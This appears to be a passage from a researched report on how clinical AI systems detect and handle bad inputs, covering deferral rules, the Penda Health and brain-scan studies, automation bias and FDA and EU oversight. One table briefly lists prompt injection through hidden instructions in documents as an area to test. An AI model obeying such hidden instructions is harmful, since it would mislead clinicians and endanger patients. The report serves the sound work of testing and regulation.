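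$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max})+\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

The penalty for deferring a familiar input is *c*ᵢₙ, and the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one is *c*ₒᵤₜ. The score *s(x)* is how many times more likely the input *x* is among familiar inputs than among unfamiliar ones.

With costs of 0.05 and 0.35 and a model that is 94% sure, the first term is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, which is too small to cause deferral on its own. For a familiar image with a score of 100, the second term adds 0.0035, and the system answers. For an unfamiliar image with a score of 0.1, it adds 3.5, and the system defers despite the model's confidence. Estimating *s(x)* is difficult because the designer has to make assumptions about inputs the model has never received.

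### Choosing a response

The reason for a flag affects which response makes sense. A second opinion may resolve an ambiguous X-ray, but it won't help with an X-ray of the wrong patient. The main options are:

| Response | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | The input is unusable and a delay does little harm | The patient never gets a result |
| Ask for the input again | Typing errors, blurred photographs and brief faults | The same faulty scale gives the same wrong number |
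| Answer with a warning | The doubt is small and the answer is easy to correct | A busy reader uses the answer and ignores the warning |
| Fall back to a simpler method | A safe method exists that doesn't need the suspect input | The method is less accurate, or uses the same bad value |
| Send the case to a person | The conflict requires judgement or facts outside the record | Staff are slow to respond, or see only the same wrong data |

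If the weight is in the wrong unit, the best first step is to ask the nurse again. A second MRI of the patient with the metal hip implant would probably have the same gap, so the hospital could take an ordinary CT scan instead of generating a synthetic one.

Some responses work best in sequence, as in the IDx-DR trial, which went from retakes to eye drops to referral. Rejecting an input without offering a next step mostly leaves the patient to deal with the problem, as happened in the Thai clinics.

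A system also needs a default for flags that nobody answers. Holding a routine prescription until morning may be safe, but delaying a stroke drug could do more harm than a small dosing error. The software should therefore alert someone else after a set time, which should be shorter for urgent treatment.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The nurse who entered the weight needs to see the new and earlier values, with a specific question about the unit. That nurse is also best placed to weigh the patient again. A pharmacist who reviews the order later needs to know when and how staff measured the weight, and needs a second weight from another source. Without a second weight, the pharmacist can only repeat the calculation with the same weight, as in the alteplase case.

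A specialist who receives a rejected scan needs the original image and the patient's history, because the software's reason for rejecting it may be wrong. An engineer needs to know which scanner and software version were used and how many similar flags there have been, which could reveal a fault that no single case shows.

The mother of the child on the bed scale in Pennsylvania had information but not the authority to act on it. A person who approves an AI agent's actions needs both.

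### Ratings for a brain-scan product

A system can also grade its flags and interrupt people only when the doubt is serious. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe such a monitor from Stanford University in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They tested it on an FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

The monitor uses only the final answer from the product. Five separate neural networks, which the researchers trained for the same task on public data, also examine each scan. The monitor counts how many of them agree with the product and converts the count into a colour.

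| Rating | When the product reports bleeding | When the product reports no bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | All five agree | All five agree |
| Yellow | Three or four agree | One to four agree |
| Red | Two or fewer agree | None agree |

Green means the radiologist can be more confident in the answer than usual, and yellow means about as confident as usual. Red is a suggestion to set the answer aside and read the scan in the normal way. The monitor responds to doubtful answers whatever their cause, so it will miss a bad input that leads all six models to the same wrong answer.

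The researchers used 2,919 scans, of which 45% showed bleeding. The product was wrong on 592, and at least one submodel disagreed in 454 of those cases. In the other 138, all five agreed with the wrong answer, so the scan received a green rating. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were missed haemorrhages. Of the green answers, 8.5% were wrong, compared with 20% of all the product's answers. Most of the 138 scans showed extremely faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

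They also estimated the value of the red ratings at three rates of bleeding, close to those in different parts of their hospital. In the table, the gain is the relative increase in the product's accuracy if radiologists correct every wrong answer rated red. A false alarm is a right answer rated red.

| Scans with bleeding | Gain when product reports bleeding | False alarms | Gain when product reports no bleeding | False alarms |
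|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that when the product reports no bleeding, the benefit clearly outweighs the false alarms only at the 30% rate. That may be too pessimistic, because it gives a false alarm and a missed haemorrhage similar weight. Judging by the figures, at a 5% rate the red ratings on these answers would catch about four missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans and raise about 14 false alarms. By the reasoning of Chow's rule, those 18 reviews are worthwhile if missing a haemorrhage is more than about five times as bad as having to do a review, which it surely is.

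The larger uncertainty is how radiologists would respond to the ratings. None used them in this study, and the calculation assumes that radiologists would correct every wrong answer rated red.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

A study at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, measured how clinicians responded to graded alerts. The clinics are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's earlier software used fixed decision trees for some common conditions. Along with other improvements, the trees helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but they couldn't cover the variety of patients clinicians saw.

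*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review what the clinician enters. Each time the clinician leaves a main field, such as the notes or the diagnosis, GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave the entry unchanged. The tool checks for poor decisions as well as bad inputs, and missing vital signs are meant to trigger a red alert.

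Early tests showed that a correct alert can easily fail to help. Penda first considered running the review when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Red alerts about incomplete histories were reasonable but so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold. In one version, acknowledging an alert started another review while the entry was still half-written, which could produce another alert.

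The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, with about half of the clinicians using AI Consult. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated a sample of the records. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The table shows the share of visits that physicians rated as having an error, grouped by the last colour the tool gave or would have given.

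| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Diagnoses and treatment plans with worse colours had more errors, but a third of the treatment plans rated green still contained an error. For the choice of tests, the colours carried almost no information about errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

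Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on alerts by measuring the share of visits in which the last review was still red. At first it was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The model did not change, so much of the improvement probably came from the changes Penda made around it.

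### Ignored advice and over-reliance

Clinicians can ignore a tool's good advice and follow its bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found both problems at Penda. The study covered 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of AI Consult. In 62% of visits, the advice led to no change in the record. Clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

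Clinicians may have accepted bad advice less readily than the 58% suggests. A later audit of the most serious cases found that the model had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes, so the error would appear in the final record even if the clinician had ignored the model. Endorsing an existing mistake is still a failure of the check, but it differs from persuading a clinician to make a new one. A loss of confidence in the tool may explain the low figure for beneficial advice. Clinicians in a related study reported losing confidence when its suggestions didn't suit their clinics, and the 2024 version sometimes suggested tests or drugs that were unavailable.

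*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the newer version with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

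Expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. In at least two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed at least part of the advice, so a hospital that counted only dismissed alerts would miss them.

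False alarms can't explain much of this, since most of the alerts were sound. The number of alerts may matter more. In the 2025 study, about 45% of visits initially produced a red alert, and a clinician with a full waiting room may not have time to act on every reasonable suggestion. The trial also offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 study included coaching. Some alerts did change care. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi said AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

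Withholding a doubtful answer should prevent clinicians from over-relying on it, because they never see it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some decisions the AI's prediction was wrong, and one group saw that prediction while another saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table compares their decisions on these difficult items with decisions made without AI.

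| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The overall difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The detector in this experiment was also better than any real one, because it used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. So even nearly perfect detection didn't bring clinicians back to the pattern of decisions they made without AI.

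Developers who test a deferral system by combining its answers with old human decisions will miss this effect. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) notes that people in one such evaluation had labelled their cases without knowing they were part of a human-AI team. In the pharmacist example, the 3% error rate should come from cases in which the pharmacist knows the software has deferred.

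Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The visible predictions for other conditions may also have distracted them. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. A more specific message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: the X-ray is unreadable", might prevent the misunderstanding, but the experiment tested only the general message.

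## Who is responsible for the check under FDA policy

Four parties can share the duty to check an AI system's inputs. The device maker sells the finished product, and a separate model developer may have supplied the language model inside it. The hospital installs the product and supplies the data, and the clinician acts on the answer. FDA deals mainly with the maker because it regulates medical devices, not the practice of medicine.

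Much of what FDA has published on the subject is not legally binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper that the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) is a final guidance, but even final guidance only makes recommendations, except where it cites a law or regulation.

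| Document | Status | What it covers on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA regulations on quality systems, labelling and incident reports | Binding | Makers must validate the device, give adequate directions for use and report serious incidents |
| Decision-support guidance (January 2026) | Final, not binding | Software that needs no device review if clinicians can check the basis of its advice |
| AI-enabled device guidance (January 2025) | Draft | Descriptions of input checks, compatible inputs and monitoring plans |
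| Generative AI paper (August 2026) | Discussion only | Possible tests of escalation, deferral, implausible values and tool errors |

### Duties that already bind makers and hospitals

FDA regulations require device makers to run a quality system, and a duty to deal with bad inputs follows from that, though no general FDA regulation requires a dosing program to check a patient's weight. A maker must validate its design under actual or simulated conditions of use, validate or verify design changes before introducing them, and use complaints to look for the causes of faulty products. Since February 2026 the regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device quality, which FDA considers substantially similar to the old requirements.

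Makers also have to plan for mistakes by users. In the draft guidance, FDA quotes a statement from its 1996 manufacturing rule that makers are expected to identify hazards in normal and fault conditions, including those caused by user error, and to reduce any unacceptable risk. If a nurse enters a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kg, the maker therefore can't dismiss the error as the nurse's problem. The maker can still choose the remedy, such as a required unit field, a comparison with earlier weights or a warning in the manual. The warning is the cheapest option for the maker but probably the least effective, because the nurse would have to remember it while typing.

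Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but they need not report a wrong weight they catch before the patient gets the dose. The maker may therefore never learn that its weight field makes this mistake easy.

FDA doesn't always examine these arrangements before a product goes on sale. Many makers use the 510(k) route, as UpDoc did for its insulin program, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality system rules during that review.

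### What the 2025 draft asks makers to show

In the draft, FDA distinguishes the AI-enabled device, which is the whole product, from the model, only the mathematical construct that turns new input data into a prediction. Range checks, gatekeepers, screens and alerts that ship with the product are part of the device. A maker therefore can't defend a wrong dose by showing that the model calculated correctly from the patient weight it received.

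FDA's most direct request about bad inputs is in the section on describing the model, where it asks makers to describe "any quality control criteria or algorithms" for the input data, including those that use AI or come from another company. Makers should also explain how the quality measures suit the intended patients and setting. For an eye-screening product, this would cover the part that rejects blurred photographs. Because of the word "any", a maker with no such check has nothing to describe. FDA also doesn't ask here for the check's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so a reviewer could learn that a check exists without learning how many bad photographs it lets through.

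The rules for test data make it harder to hide a missing check. FDA asks makers to process test data only in ways that represent real use, and to justify any exclusions by showing that they match what the final product does. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 200 of them blurred, and the model is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If the maker leaves out the blurred photographs, it can report 95%, but that figure describes the product only if it also rejects blurred photographs in clinics. The maker should then say that a fifth of the photographs get no result, a problem that the Thai clinics discovered only when they used Google's software.

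Some of the work passes to the hospital through the labelling. Under the draft, the labelling should include instructions for preparing input data, a list of compatible equipment or its specifications, and an explanation of what happens if the device loses an input. It should also include instructions to help sites ensure that input data are "compatible and appropriate for the device". FDA's example is a field called "sex", which may mean sex at birth in the hospital's system and self-reported sex in the manufacturer's. Both systems would accept the same values, so a format check would not catch the difference. Someone has to compare the definitions when the hospital installs the product.

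Such an instruction doesn't by itself create an FDA duty for the hospital. The maker must provide adequate directions for use, and FDA can act against a maker that doesn't, but whether a hospital's IT department follows them is mostly a matter for its own management, its contracts and the courts. A clear instruction may still affect who pays after an injury, because the maker can point out that the hospital ignored it. Makers therefore have a reason to write long lists of conditions that few hospitals could meet. In the draft, FDA partly guards against this by asking makers to describe the expected skills and training of the people who prepare the data, and to keep the instructions consistent with what the makers tested.

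Hospitals take on more responsibility for the check when they can change a product's settings. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to describe every setting that users can configure, including alert thresholds, and to say who may change it and what training they need. If a clinic relaxes the threshold for rejecting photographs because its patients live far from a specialist, it is making a safety decision, and the maker may not have tested the new threshold.

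FDA asks makers to test robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in input data, where the risk justifies it. Makers should also report results separately for different equipment and clinical sites, and FDA suggests in the draft that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For products that assist a clinician, the test should often compare clinicians working with and without the product, since the model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether people use it safely. This comparison could reveal that clinicians overlook a warning about a bad input, which a test of the detector alone would miss.

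The section on monitoring comes closest to treating bad inputs as a routine risk. FDA suggests that makers watch for shifts in input data and for damage in the data pipeline, such as missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. A monitoring plan should also include how the maker will deploy corrections. However, FDA generally doesn't require a plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device require one. A plan may be necessary for a new type of device on the De Novo route, which IDx-DR took, and FDA can make one a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. FDA also acknowledges that makers can't completely control the places where hospitals use their products. A maker can hardly detect missing values in a hospital's records unless the hospital shares some data or runs the monitor itself.

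FDA has not finalized the guidance, and the published text is still marked as a draft that is not for implementation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version on the B-list, which holds guidances that the agency intends to publish as resources permit. Makers can use the draft as an indication of what reviewers may ask, but they can't treat it as settled policy.

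### Software that relies on the clinician's judgement

Some clinical decision support software doesn't go through device review because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device in 2016. The January 2026 guidance explains how FDA interprets the exclusion. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians ordinarily use and discuss. It must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

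Software for urgent decisions usually fails the last condition, because the clinician has no time for such a review. FDA was more permissive about software that gives only one recommendation. In 2026 it said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A program that recommends an antibiotic dose to a hospital pharmacist could qualify for the exclusion if it displays the guideline, the formula and the patient's weight. But if the recorded weight is 154 kg and the patient weighs 70 kg, the pharmacist can follow every step of the calculation and still approve more than twice the right dose, because reviewing the software's reasoning does not verify its inputs.

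The guidance recommends that the software identify the input information it needs and give instructions on how to obtain it and on data quality. It also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the clinician. The weight of 154 kg is neither missing nor corrupted, and it counts as unexpected only if the software compares it with something else. A developer that wanted to support the pharmacist's judgement would show last month's weight beside the new one, but no FDA reviewer would check for this.

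The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since reviewing every program that displays a guideline would be wasteful. It works best if the clinician knows the patient or can see the original data. Experience at Penda Health gives some reason for caution, because clinicians there often did not act on sound advice and sometimes followed harmful advice.

### Tests proposed for generative AI

FDA's 2026 discussion paper covers products built on models that generate text or other open-ended output. The agency is considering testing them in a way that broadly resembles how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. The maker would first run a large set of tests outside the clinic and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions.

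The amount of evidence would depend on what the product does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk, although both only provide information. Adding a reminder to "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.

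Innolitics lists ten areas of testing. Five of them bear directly on bad inputs:

| Area | What the tests would examine | A relevant bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and escalation | How soon the product escalates as a conversation develops, and whether it does so too often or too rarely | A patient mentions chest pain late in a chat about diet |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence, for example about contested or outdated information | A record contains a superseded guideline |
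| Quantitative analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values | 154 pounds entered as 154 kg |
| Scope | Prompt injection, manipulation and drift outside the intended use, with excessive refusal also counted as a failure | A document contains a hidden instruction |
| Agent skills | Recognition of tool errors, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions | A failed allergy query returns an empty list |

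The examples in the last column are illustrations, not FDA's test cases. The usefulness of the tests would depend heavily on which cases their designers choose. A simple range check would catch a weight of 1,540 kg, which is implausible for anyone. A product could pass a test made up only of such values and still accept 154 kg for a patient who weighed 71 kg last month. Likewise, the experiments with agents showed that a tool that reports an explicit error is much easier to handle than one that reports success and returns nothing.

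Counting excessive escalation and refusal as failures is important because a product could otherwise pass a test of escalation by sending every patient to an emergency department, just as a language model could score well on erroneous notes by flagging all of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also asks FDA to count harm in both directions when it judges a product's risk.

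Under a central principle of the paper, FDA would evaluate the final product as the maker intends to deploy it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same focus on the deployed device. The principle favours neither model-level nor system-level detection. Given the weight of 154 kg, a product could pass because its language model asked about the unit or because ordinary software compared the weight with an earlier one.

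That neutrality lets makers choose the better method for each fault, but a single score for the finished product doesn't show how much each method contributed. Suppose a product catches 90 of 100 wrong values, 60 through a fixed rule and 30 through the language model. If the model developer releases an update that catches only 20 of the values the rule misses, the product's total falls to 80, even though neither the hospital nor the maker has changed anything. Reporting the two contributions separately would show how much of the product's safety depends on another company's model.

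Test cases are also limited to faults that somebody thought of. The second stage would help because it could use real patient inputs. One option is shadow deployment, the kind of silent trial that exposed the X-ray system's poor results in Vietnam. Innolitics reports that FDA would not require a prospective clinical study in every case.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that monitoring finds failures that no earlier study could predict and that early studies can bankrupt small companies. The argument is fair for rare faults. If an input error affects one patient in 50,000, a study of 1,000 patients has only about a 2% chance of including it. The argument is much weaker for common faults such as unit errors, which a maker can test thoroughly without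 exposing any patient to them.

FDA may also lack the power to make the exchange work. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, while the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, a question the paper leaves open. Under the quality system rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative product can get worse without its maker making a distinct change. Lenz also says that FDA's device centre has been reluctant in practice to accept later data in place of earlier evidence.

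Formal rules may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, individual decisions such as the clearance of UpDoc are the best evidence makers have of what FDA will accept.

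### When another company supplies the model

Responsibility is harder to assign when the device maker doesn't control the model. Under the discussion paper, the maker would still have to evaluate its finished device. The company that developed the foundation model might have no direct duty to FDA, even if its update caused a failure.

The paper's main proposal for model developers is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would submit information to FDA in confidence, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, FDA would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, safeguards, audit logs and commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical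 use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe.

Such a file could help a maker deal with bad inputs. If a developer has found that its model often fills in missing laboratory values, the maker could block calculations until every required field is complete. But the developer might let the maker refer to the file but not read it. FDA's reviewer would then know about the weakness, while the engineers building the check would not. A short summary of known input failures, published or shared under contract, would be more useful to those engineers than a confidential file.

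Developers may also see little reason to submit a file. FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to disclose and asks what would make the file useful. A good file could help a developer attract device makers as customers, but this incentive is weak for a company that earns most of its revenue outside medicine.

Updates are the more urgent problem, because they can change a product that hospitals already use. FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate them, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Possible responses range from keeping internal records to getting FDA's authorisation first. If a maker can anticipate a change, it could use a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA approves the type of change and the tests for it in advance. Covington mentions contracts and technical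 controls as ways to manage updates from outside. A contract could require notice of an update, and a technical control could keep the product on a fixed version of the model.

A maker that can't keep the model version from changing can rerun its tests regularly, and Innolitics has proposed doing this every night. A real decline is easier to distinguish from chance when each run has more cases. If the product in the earlier example normally catches 90% of wrong values and each run uses 100 new cases, the number caught will typically vary by about three by chance, so a fall from 90 to 80 stands out. With 20 cases, the same decline would be expected to lower the number from 18 to 16, which could easily be chance. A maker could combine several nights' results, but the faulty version would stay in use for longer.

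Monitoring may need to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. The maker can usually test the foundation model only from outside. It can see that its product has started to miss unit errors, but only the foundation model's developer can explain what changed in training. Requiring the maker to test its product therefore works best if the developer is also required to answer questions about updates.

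### Who should carry the burden

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Much of the disagreement is about who should evaluate a product and who should monitor it once hospitals use it.

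Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the check. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is plausible for faults inside the product, because a hospital can't inspect the training data and a doctor with ten minutes for a patient can't test how a program responds to missing values.

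The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Device companies could accept the same wording, because nearly everyone agrees that higher-risk products need more scrutiny. It is harder to decide whether a doctor's presence justifies requiring less evidence from the maker.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, model developers and health systems among others, wants FDA to consider the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output, that person's qualifications and how urgent the decision is. A tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later visit would therefore count as less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber also wants the requirements to rise gradually with risk, because sharp boundaries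 would encourage makers to design their products around the categories instead of the real dangers.

The Chamber is right that the path matters, but even a highly qualified reviewer can't catch a failed allergy query that the screen doesn't show. If FDA gives makers credit for human review, it should also ask what information the reviewer will see and test whether reviewers catch wrong inputs. Otherwise, a maker could reduce its own burden by adding an approval button, and the clinician would become responsible for the check without gaining any way to do it.

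The Chamber also objects to tests that treat a product as generally competent. It prefers tests of specific tasks, including recognising when a case needs escalation, and it wants industry and standards bodies to help develop them. Specific tests would suit input checks, because a product may be good at spotting unit errors but poor at spotting omissions. Makers would have a conflict of interest if they chose the faults FDA uses to test their products. Independent evaluators could reduce this conflict by keeping some test cases secret.

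An earlier consultation on monitoring produced a similar division. Hospitals and medical groups wanted monitoring but considered it the manufacturers' job, MedTech Dive reports. MDMA, a trade group for device manufacturers, argued that locked models, which don't change on their own after release, may carry less risk and not need monitoring after sale. But locking a model only prevents failures caused by changes in the model itself, not those caused by changes in the patients, the scanners or the hospital's software. The arrival of COVID-19, for example, changed what a fever meant for sepsis alerts, and would have done so even if the model never changed.

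Hospitals also differ greatly in their ability to manage AI systems. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) wrote to FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other organisations. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems. A rural hospital may have nobody who knows that a model is failing, let alone a committee that can switch it off, as the one at Michigan's large university hospital did.

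### Whether responsibility should follow the power to fix a fault

In general form, the provider groups' argument is that whoever can fix a fault most easily should be responsible for it. Legal scholars have a similar idea, the cheapest cost avoider, under which the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost would pay for it. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends less on preventing each injury.

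Suppose 500 hospitals use the same dosing program, and each would have to spend $10,000 to add its own check for units, for a total of $5 million. If the maker could add the check once for $50,000, the maker is responsible for it under the principle. Patients at hospitals that would never have added a check would also benefit if the maker adds it. By the same reasoning, hospitals are responsible for switching to metric-only scales, because a software update can't replace a scale.

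Many faults are less tidy. The party that can prevent a fault is often different from the one that is likely to notice it first:

| Fault | Who can prevent it | Who may notice it first |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds entered as kilograms | The maker, with a compulsory unit field, or the hospital, with metric-only scales | The nurse or pharmacist |
| "Sex" has different meanings in two systems | The hospital's IT staff, if the maker has defined the field | Possibly nobody |
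| A failed query returns an empty allergy list | Whoever wrote the connection to the record | An engineer reading the logs |
| A model update weakens the detection of unit errors | The model developer | The maker, if it reruns its tests |
| Bright light spoils retinal photographs | The clinic | The camera operator |
| A new disease changes what a fever means | Nobody | Nurses who receive too many alerts |

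The party that can repair a fault has to know about it first. A maker could add a unit field within weeks, but only if hospitals report the errors that nurses catch. If only the party that can make the repair were responsible, everyone else could stay silent. The principle therefore needs a second duty, to tell that party when a fault appears. Current reporting rules require this for serious injuries but not for most of the near misses from which a maker could learn.

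A second objection is that companies and hospitals can choose how much power they have. A maker could ship a product without logs and then say it had no way to detect bad inputs. A hospital might decline to install a monitor because an ignored alarm would look worse in court than no alarm. A rule based on the power each party actually has would reward both. It would be better to judge each party by what it could reasonably have done, including what it could have built or requested in a contract. Regulators and courts would find this harder to assess, but it wouldn't reward anyone for giving up control.

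Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as hospitals, to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control that data. FDA has no equivalent rule for hospitals. A 2026 amendment postponed the EU duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The wording fits a clinic that sends photographs of the wrong kind of patient better than a nurse who mistypes one weight, since a single value can't be representative. How far the duty extends is also debatable when a maker supplies both the camera and the software, because the clinic then controls only part of how the photograph is made.

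The principle is hardest to apply to clinicians, because they act last and can nearly always stop a treatment. That power is useful only when they have a reason to use it, so it isn't enough to make them responsible for almost everything. A doctor who sees that a patient's recorded weight has doubled in a month and ignores the warning had the information needed to stop the treatment. If the screen shows only a dose of 154 mg, calculated correctly from the recorded weight, the doctor lacks that information, and responsibility belongs mainly with those who decided what the screen would show.

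The principle is also harder to apply to small hospitals with few resources. A rural hospital may legally control its own data but have nobody who can compare field definitions or read a drift chart. The maker knows who its customers are, and in its 2025 draft the FDA already asks makers to describe the intended users, their training and the setting. If safe use depends on a data engineer the hospital doesn't have, the maker can provide the service, simplify the installation or decline to recommend the product for that setting.
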